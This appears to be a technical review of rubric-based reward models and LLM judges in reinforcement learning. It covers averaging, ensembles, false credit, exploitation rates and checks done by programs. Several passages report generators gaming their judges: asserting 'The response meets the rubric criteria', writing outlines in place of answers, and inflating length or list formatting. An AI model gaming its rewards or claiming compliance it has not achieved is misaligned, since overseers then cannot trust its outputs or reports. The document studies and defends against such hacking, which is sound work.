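Gunjal and colleagues argue that preference reward models tend to learn superficial features of the answers people preferred, such as length and formatting. A rubric instead ties the reward to qualities an expert would look for, stated in words people can read. If a holistic judge gives a bad answer 8 out of 10, the mark doesn't show what went wrong. With a rubric, a developer can find the criterion the judge wrongly credited and rewrite it.

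Viswanathan and colleagues add that a judge without a list has to decide which qualities matter as well as whether the answer has them. They wanted each requirement to cover a single aspect of quality and to be as objective as possible, because wrongly rewarding a bad answer often harms reinforcement learning more than wrongly rejecting a good one. Narrow questions should also reduce the influence of style. A confident tone may raise an overall mark, but it shouldn't change a judge's decision about whether an answer recommends 150 mEq.

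In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one of the two answers was a jumble of several languages. A judge that gave one overall mark awarded both answers 100 out of 100. The same judge with a checklist gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. Viswanathan and colleagues also use small programs to check requirements that seem to allow an exact test, but here the program passed both answers, which shows that a crude check can pass a bad answer even when the question is narrow.

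### What averaging removes

Suppose a rubric has K criteria of equal weight. The error in each verdict has variance s², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean error:

[Ks² + K(K − 1)rs²] / K² = s² (r + (1 − r)/K)

With ten criteria and independent errors (r = 0), the variance of the average score is 0.1s², a tenth of the variance of a single verdict. With r = 0.5 it is 0.55s², and using a hundred criteria would reduce it only to 0.505s². The variance never falls below rs², however many criteria are used.

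*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the probability that a rubric, scored as a sum of criteria, prefers the worse of two answers. The bound falls towards zero as criteria are added if each criterion is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, but it levels off if the errors are correlated.

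Gao and colleagues' formula gives the share of an apparent gain from training that is real. If quality and the error in a single mark both have variance s², half of the gain is real. Scoring against ten criteria raises that share to 91 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 65 percent if the correlation between errors is r = 0.5.

Averaging also changes which errors are most worth exploiting. Each verdict's error has a part shared by all the criteria, with variance rs², and a part specific to that criterion, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific parts by K. With ten criteria and r = 0.5, the shared part contributes a variance of 0.5s² to the average, and the specific parts contribute 0.05s². If all the components of the score are normally distributed, selecting for a high score raises each one in proportion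 to its variance, so about 91 percent of the undeserved gain comes from the shared error.

Longer lists of criteria protect against tricks that fool the judge on one criterion, but not against a feature that raises its scores on all of them. If the reward is the average of ten scores, a phrase that raises one score by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the reward. A confident tone that raises all ten scores by 0.1 adds the full 0.1, as it would with a single mark. The tone also works across prompts, like self-praise in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

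Asking the same question repeatedly also doesn't correct a judge's consistent biases. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score every requirement 25 times and used the average, which reduces random variation between replies. But if the judge consistently overrates confident answers, the average will overrate them too.

### The earlier test with ensembles

Before rubric rewards became common, researchers tried averaging the scores of several preference reward models (an *ensemble*) on a single question. A rubric averages one model's scores on several questions, but the formula for the mean error is the same.

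In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

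In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall when Coste and colleagues used the ensemble's lowest score or the disagreement penalty. With the plain mean, it fell if the labels were noisy, although the ensemble still ended well ahead of the average single model. Coste and colleagues point out that one member's overestimate still raises the mean, so the generator can exploit it. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably limited improvement. A rubric's weighted sum is also a kind of mean, so these results support cautious ways of combining verdicts more than they support the usual rubric formula.

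Five proxies that share a pretrained model and a training set are likely to share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each five times on human preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

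The more diverse ensembles did better. In best-of-n sampling on a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the summaries they selected above the untuned generator's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for single models. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores often fell during training against single models, but with the diverse ensembles they fell only when the members were the smallest size tested. A different evaluator, which had not been trained on the preference data, detected more hacking, so an evaluator that shares training data with the judges can make the result look better than it is.

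Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the diverse ensembles had failed to prevent. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the generator's answers were. In the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Training for factual consistency instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the members of each ensemble gave these outputs high scores. The reward models' scores agreed less overall as training went on, but the generator still learned features that they all wrongly rewarded.

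*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the generator trained on it approaches the one that would be best for the members' average reward. This is the generator people want if the members' errors cancel in that average, but if the members share a bias, it is the best generator for the biased reward.

### Do errors on different criteria go together?

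A rubric judge is less diverse than an ensemble because one model gives all the verdicts. But its questions are more varied, so it can misjudge a dose without also misjudging clarity. How much averaging the verdicts reduces error therefore depends on how strongly errors on different criteria are correlated.

One source of correlation is the *halo effect*, long known from human graders, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the marks for its separate qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models give separate marks for five competencies to Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. After using a statistical model to account for differences between essays, judges and competencies, Sunkavalli measured how strongly each judge's five marks for an essay were still correlated.

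In a follow-up test with six inexpensive models, the median of this leftover correlation was 0.31 when the judge marked all five competencies in one call and 0.16 when it marked each in a separate call. The correlation was lower with separate calls for five of the six models. If we take these medians as r, the variance of the mean error over five criteria falls from 0.45s² to 0.33s². Independent errors would give 0.2s². Separate calls therefore help, but the same model still reads the same essay each time, and its general impression still has some effect on the marks.

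The test was exploratory, and the measure is sensitive to how the statistical model is set up. The leftover correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained people. The essays also came from students rather than from a model trained against these judges. Such training could raise the correlation by favoring answers that make a good general impression.

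Results from Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that giving different criteria to different judges would reduce the correlation between their errors less than a developer might hope. They compared several language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text, on 5,003 human-labeled judgments of single criteria. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if errors were independent. The judges' errors remained strongly related whether the language models graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Some of the agreement may come from noisy human labels or from conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric did not state.

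### Direct comparisons with holistic judges

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them either with a rubric or by giving each a single mark from 1 to 10 (Likert scoring). In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher than Likert scoring on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same four general criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

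A second set of runs used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. These runs separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer, which gives the judge or the rubric's author information that a plain judge lacks.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
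| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge the reference, and giving the judge both helped most. But all three rubric runs in this table used the hybrid method, which was also the best method in the main experiment. In this method, the judge reads the list of criteria and then gives one overall mark. The gains therefore show that it helps to tell a judge what to look for, but they provide little evidence about whether separate verdicts average out its errors.

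Gunjal and colleagues measured the quality of the finished models, but did not use a gold judge to check for exploitation during training. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, so any error that the generator learned to exploit could also have raised its test score. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because its questions have known answers, and the gain there was much smaller. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favors a model trained on them.

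Viswanathan and colleagues compared a checklist with a single mark from the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and with specialized reward models. The checklist and the single mark used nearly the same instructions and 25 samples per score. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most. They then trained the generator on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable and the other less so.

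| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Single mark from the 72B judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist with the 72B judge | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks compare its answers to general requests with another model's. The checklist was the only signal that improved the generator on all four, and on a fifth, IFEval. The single mark made the generator worse on all five. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, but it made the generator worse on FollowBench.

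The comparison with a holistic judge is close to fair here, but it too measures only final quality. DPO also gives the generator little chance to exploit the judge, because all the pairs were sampled from the generator before training. With GRPO, the generator produces new answers throughout training and can be rewarded for those that fool the judge. Even so, Viswanathan and colleagues saw apparent hacking in early experiments, where models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material, and suit the request's tone. They don't report how often the problem occurred before or after this change.

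Their results also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its value in training. On RewardBench, which checks whether a judge prefers the better of two given answers, Skywork scored 89.9 percent on difficult chat questions and 93.0 percent on safety, while the checklist scored 80.7 and 71.4 percent. Yet the generator trained with the checklist followed instructions better.

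### Rubrics that make a judge less accurate

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in areas such as mathematics and programming. Without a rubric, it chose the better answer in 55.6 percent of pairs. When it first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone and then applied it, its accuracy fell to 42.9 percent, which is worse than chance. On a large set of human preferences, its accuracy fell from 67.1 to 55.2 percent. The accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 405B fell by about as much on both tests.

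They attribute the damage to several faults in the criteria. Some are so general that almost any answer meets them, and others favor the worse answer. Redundant criteria count the same quality several times, which gives it too much weight and makes the errors correlated. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 66.8 percent, but GPT-4o still did slightly worse on the human preferences than it did with no rubric.

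Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found that rubrics improved judges of every size they tested, especially small ones. Their rubrics drew on reference answers, and the judges had to distinguish physician-approved medical answers from copies that a model had deliberately made worse. That is probably easier than choosing between two attempts by the same model at a hard question.

To repair weak rubrics, Shen and colleagues developed *recursive rubric decomposition*. A model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. The procedure removes criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and stops after rejecting 15 proposals. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With equal weights, these rubrics raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench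 to 70.0 percent. Weights that correct for correlation between the criteria raised it to 73.3 percent, but most of the improvement came from the better criteria.

The filter treats the stronger model's answer as the better one. Shen and colleagues warn that this can be wrong where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend replacing or disabling the filter in such cases.

They also used the rubrics as rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, using a variant of GRPO with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and tested it on BiGGen Bench, a broad set of open-ended tasks. The model scored 77.9 percent before training, 78.5 after training on a holistic judge's preferences, 79.2 with ordinary model-written rubrics and 82.8 with the refined ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, ordinary rubrics barely changed the overall score (67.0 percent before training, 66.9 after)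 but lowered the safety score from 70.1 to 61.0. Refined rubrics raised the overall score to 71.1 and left the safety score about the same, at 70.9.

These also measure final quality. Shen and colleagues also report that the training reward rose by up to 160 percent with refined rubrics and by 10 to 20 percent with ordinary ones. They interpret the larger rise as evidence of a stronger learning signal, but hacking could also raise the reward.

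## False credit on single criteria

The comparisons of rubrics with single marks measured how good the trained generators were, but did not check whether the training judge had applied each criterion correctly. A judge gives *false credit* when it marks a criterion as met but stronger judges find that it is not.

One false credit can change which answers training reinforces, just as a bonus for self-praise can. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) replayed groups of answers recorded during training and found that removing one false credit can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage.

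### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit by training the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against two judges. They trained it with GRPO on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from the RubricHub collection and generating 16 answers to each prompt. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as a gold judge. Each judge received the whole rubric in one call and returned an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for every criterion.

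Before choosing these two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested a range of candidates on answers from the untrained generator. They compared each candidate's verdicts with the majority vote of their reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The figures below are percentages of all verdicts.

| Candidate judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
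|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Every candidate outside the panel wrongly marked criteria as met more often than it wrongly marked them as unmet. False credit is the kind of error a generator can exploit, because it raises the reward.

The panel's verdicts are less certain evidence of the strong judge's errors than of the weak judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human graders, using a score that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By that measure the strong judge was about as good as the panel members, so some of the credits they rejected may have been deserved.

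### The exploitation rate

To follow false credit through training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the generator's answers to 300 test prompts in each field every 25 steps. They looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge marked as met at the current check but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

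The invented example below follows one medical answer from step 75 to step 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 75 | Judge, step 100 | Panel models accepting, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the starting dose | 5 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Names two side effects | 3 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to call a doctor | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | met | met | 0 of 3 |

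The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about side effects, so the rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. A majority vote would also have rejected the one about calling a doctor, raising the rate to 50 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the unanimous rule to keep their estimates conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the panel therefore found that the generator had not met most of the criteria for which it had newly gained credit.

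The rate is a share, so it can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Real gains had clearly run out, but GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. The rate in science also started high partly because the judge was already giving false credit before training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 20 percent of all science criteria, while the untrained generator's answers earned about 30 percent of the available reward from the panel. On those figures, roughly two in five of the judge's credits were false at the start.

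Larger generators also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started with an exploitation rate near 39 percent, which rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model. The panel gave the larger models higher rewards, but GPT-4o-mini ended up scoring all three similarly.

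HealthBench is a check that uses neither the training judges nor the panel. On 1,000 of its conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, the untrained generator scored 0.214. The generator trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25 percent loss, but their scores work out at 19 percent.) The generator trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed roughly level. So even training against the weak judge left the generator's HealthBench score well above its starting point. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and judges that compared answers without a rubric rated both trained generators much less favourably.

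Each configuration was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs. The contrast between the two judges still appears in both fields, and the rise under the weak judge appears at all three model sizes.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Checking every criterion with three expensive models is impractical in many training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, a measure that uses only the generator's own probabilities. It compares the generator with a copy that is given the rubric.

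During training the generator sees only the user's prompt. For this measurement, the researchers add the rubric to its instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then have the same generator compute the probability of each answer twice, with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of [log p(answer given prompt) − log p(answer given prompt and rubric)] / number of tokens

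(Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a language model's text.) The average is normally below zero, because an answer written with the rubric is more probable when the model can see the rubric. Suppose that the tokens of such an answer have a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is log 0.45 − log 0.60, or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap narrows to −0.11. The generator is then more likely to write, from the prompt alone, what it would have written with the rubric.

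This works only if answers written with the rubric are worth imitating. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel to check this. In medicine, the untrained generator earned a reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The reward with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, and training never brought the generator close to that level without the rubric. The rubric-aware answers are therefore a fairly steady target. The generator's ordinary answers move closer to that target when it learns to meet the criteria, but presumably not when it learns a phrase that merely fools GPT-4o-mini.

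In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no indication that training should stop.

A developer who stopped the medical weak-judge runs at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward relative to the best checkpoint. Relying on the training judge's reward instead would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Both losses are small, and much of the benefit of using the gap would be saved computing time, since the panel's reward for the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at step 250 of a run that continued to step 475. The gap also can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't mention, because the target is an answer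 written to satisfy that rubric.

### How judges credit criteria that answers don't meet

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, and asked it to state the structural reason for the error in one sentence. They grouped these sentences into three main types. The examples in the table are invented.

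| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that receives false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is met | 36.0% | Recommends rest and says when to return to sport | "Rest the ankle and keep it raised." |
| Implied content is taken as stated | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "You have a viral cold, so drink plenty of fluids." |
| The topic matches but the claim does not | 29.4% | States that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude | "Altitude has an important effect on boiling." |

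The most common error within these groups was crediting a criterion of the form "A and B" when the answer contained only one. It made up 32.9 percent of all false credits. In another 16.6 percent, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. The judges made the "A and B" error even though they were instructed to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing.

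The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both. They also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. The method may account for some of the similarity, since both judges used the same grading instructions and a single model described all the errors and was instructed to mention only their logical structure.

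If the errors are classified correctly, better-written criteria could prevent some of them. A developer can split "recommends rest and says when to return to sport" into two criteria, as Shen and colleagues' procedure does with overly broad criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also cites evidence that excessive complexity makes automated raters agree less with people. But splitting compound criteria would address only about a third of the false credits, and a judge can still read a simple claim into an answer that never makes it.

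Fan and Yoon tested how much judges' grades depend on whether an answer contains the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. In one, GPT-5.5 deleted only the content needed to meet the criterion. In the other, it deleted only the generic statements. The judges then graded both versions.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
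|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The newer judge was more sensitive to the deletions but still left most of the credit in place. These percentages show that credit often depends little on the passage that is supposed to earn it. They don't estimate how often the judges err on ordinary answers, because some of the original credits may already have been false and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content behind. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have checkups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

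### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A generator can also earn false credit by saying that its answer meets the requirements, a claim that can work for almost any criterion and prompt. The CHERRL researchers added a bonus for self-praise to the reward, but in *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar habit grow under an ordinary rubric judge.

The researchers compared two ways of preparing a generator for reinforcement learning. In one, they gave a larger teacher model each rubric, told it to maximize the score, and trained the generator to copy the teacher's answers. In the other, called *on-policy distillation*, the generator wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric. At each word, it learned to match the probabilities that the teacher, which could see the rubric, gave to the possible next words. The researchers then trained both generators on science rubrics,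 with Qwen3-32B judging each criterion yes or no without explanation.

One prompt called for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer from the generator that had copied the teacher's answers included claims that the required formulas had been presented and derived, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks. The other generator's answer contained actual formulas and received 0.648.

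To see how common this was, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed correctness. They had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to provide a supporting quotation for each content criterion it marked as met. A program then withdrew credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The table shows the results after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

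| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original mean score | Mean score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The judge's new verdicts lowered the mean from 0.830 to 0.422, and the program's check of the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. Qwen3-32B could therefore identify many of the empty claims when instructed to look for evidence.

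The false credit also weakened the training signal. For 41.2 percent of the prompts, all eight of the generator's answers received full marks, so the rubric scores gave GRPO no basis for reinforcing answers that contained a derivation over those that only claimed to.

The regrading covered only flagged answers, so it could hardly have changed the score of a generator that had 1.7 percent of its answers flagged. A fairer comparison comes from a fixed test set on which GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, on-policy distillation scored 0.735 on science and copying scored 0.682. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815. On-policy distillation still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin.

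Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers may have mixed some claims of compliance with real content, because the teacher was told to maximize the score. Copying those answers would make such claims common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reward. Yang and colleagues add that such a habit can spread quickly if the same template criterion appears in many rubrics, because training then reinforces a shortcut that satisfies it on every prompt.

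The problem persisted in another run, where the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score. The generator trained on these answers began to write outlines. Its answer to why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and "Discuss the performance implications", and received all 30 available points. After 896 steps, 42.6 percent of answers contained at least five bullet points of this kind. Regrading for evidence lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

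In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against Rubric-ARM, a judge that compares two answers using a rubric. They tested the model on IFEval, whose instructions, such as word limits, a program can check. After training, 56 of its 541 answers explicitly claimed to comply, up from one before, although the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0.

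Training against a judge that only reads doesn't always produce this habit. When trained against Rubric-RM, a similar judge, the model made just one explicit claim of compliance, and its IFEval figure rose to 75.0 percent.

### Checking by program

One of Liu and Wang's test prompts asked for a reply in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The judges compared two replies, one with 16 p's and one with 13. Rubric-ARM preferred the reply with 13 in every trial, whichever came first. Liu and Wang's own judge, which can run short Python programs, counted the letters and preferred the correct reply in all six runs.

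Claiming to follow an instruction cannot change the result of a count. When Liu and Wang used this judge as the reward for GRPO, the generator followed all instructions on 76.0 percent of IFEval prompts, and at most two of its answers claimed compliance. Their judge also differs from Rubric-ARM in that it scores each answer separately and uses rubrics written from the instructions alone, so the programs may not be the only reason for these results.

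Many criteria ask for a particular value that a program could check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a method that uses such checks to train models to answer questions about images. A language model called the *extractor* finds the value that the answer gives, and a program compares it with the correct one. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and positions in an image. For criteria that need interpretation, a language model gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

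The method also withholds the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it into its report of what the answer said. It withholds the image from both the extractor and the judge, because a model that could see it might solve the problem itself and credit an answer that never gave a solution.

In one example, the question was which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer described the process at length and referred to "the main heat exchange vessel" but never used the word "boiler". A language-model judge gave it full credit because the description matched a boiler's function. The extractor found no named component, so the program gave it no credit.

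To test the safeguards, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each of four kinds. Some discussed the question without giving a final answer, some were irrelevant, some were plausible but wrong, and some were adversarial, using tricks the researchers had found by searching for ways to fool the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on ordinary answers and the percentage of verdicts that wrongly gave credit on three of the four kinds of faulty answer.

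| Setting | Correct on ordinary answers | False credit: no final answer | False credit: plausible but wrong | False credit: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on context | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking by program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Irrelevant answers received little false credit in any setting. On ordinary answers, the judge was slightly more accurate without the programs, so a developer who tested only on such answers would see no reason to use the programs. Their benefit appears on answers like those a generator might discover in training.

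The safeguards reduced false credit by only a few percentage points. With all of them in place, adversarial answers still received false credit on 21.4 percent of the criteria that a program checked. The program's comparison is exact, but it relies on a language model to extract values from the answer, and that model can supply a value that isn't in the answer.

Yu and colleagues trained a generator, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with RLR³ and, for comparison, with rewards based only on whether the final answer was correct. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. On three training sets, it reached 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with final-answer rewards, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR³. RLR³'s higher scores don't isolate the effect of better checking, because it also rewards intermediate steps and combines the criteria differently. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with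 the best average on those same benchmarks.

A program can't check criteria such as "asks where the patient lives" by comparing values. For these, Fan and Yoon have the judge score three things from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The answer's credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three scores. If a judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for containing the required question, the credit is 0.1. An answer with a wrong figure might get 1 for containing the information but 0 for satisfying the criterion, so it earns no credit.

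The same judge gives all three scores, so an answer that gets false credit on one may also get it on the others. Fan and Yoon tested the evidence checks by removing them from their full method, which also revises the rubric during training. Without the checks, a 4-billion-parameter generator's accuracy score on the hard subset of HealthBench fell from 13.0 to 11.8, and a related image model's score on questions about dental X-rays fell from 26.4 to 23.8. Each figure comes from a single training run.

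## What the list of criteria leaves out

A judge that checked every criterion correctly but ignored everything else could still train a generator to write worse answers, because the generator could raise its score by sacrificing qualities the list does not mention. The generator would be exploiting gaps in the rubric, which a more accurate judge would not fix.

### When an omission does harm

Economists studied this problem in people first. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher paid according to test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. The argument assumes that effort on one task makes effort on another harder, and that the worker would put some effort into each task without a bonus. A bonus for the measured task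 then draws effort away from the unmeasured one, and the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied similar reasoning to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy reward covers only some of them. Because the attributes draw on limited resources, an optimizer can keep raising the proxy by taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits. They give conditions under which this makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low. A text can only get so bad, so the damage is more limited, but the mechanism is the same.

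Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of its coverage and its accuracy, and the generator has one unit of effort to divide between them. Each attribute improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so each additional bit of effort improves it less. The rubric measures only coverage.

| Effort on coverage | Effort on accuracy | Rubric score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
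| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As training moves effort towards coverage, the rubric score keeps rising, while quality rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with flawed judges, but here the judge makes no mistakes. Giving accuracy a small weight in the rubric helps only a little. If coverage has 90 percent of the weight and accuracy 10 percent, the score is highest when 81/82 of the effort goes to coverage, which gives a quality of 1.10.

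This result depends on the budget being fixed. If training also doubled the budget by making the generator more capable, using all of it on coverage would give a quality of 1.41, up from 1.34 at the start. Improving one attribute may also improve another. For example, a generator that learns the correct dose of a drug improves both its coverage and its accuracy.

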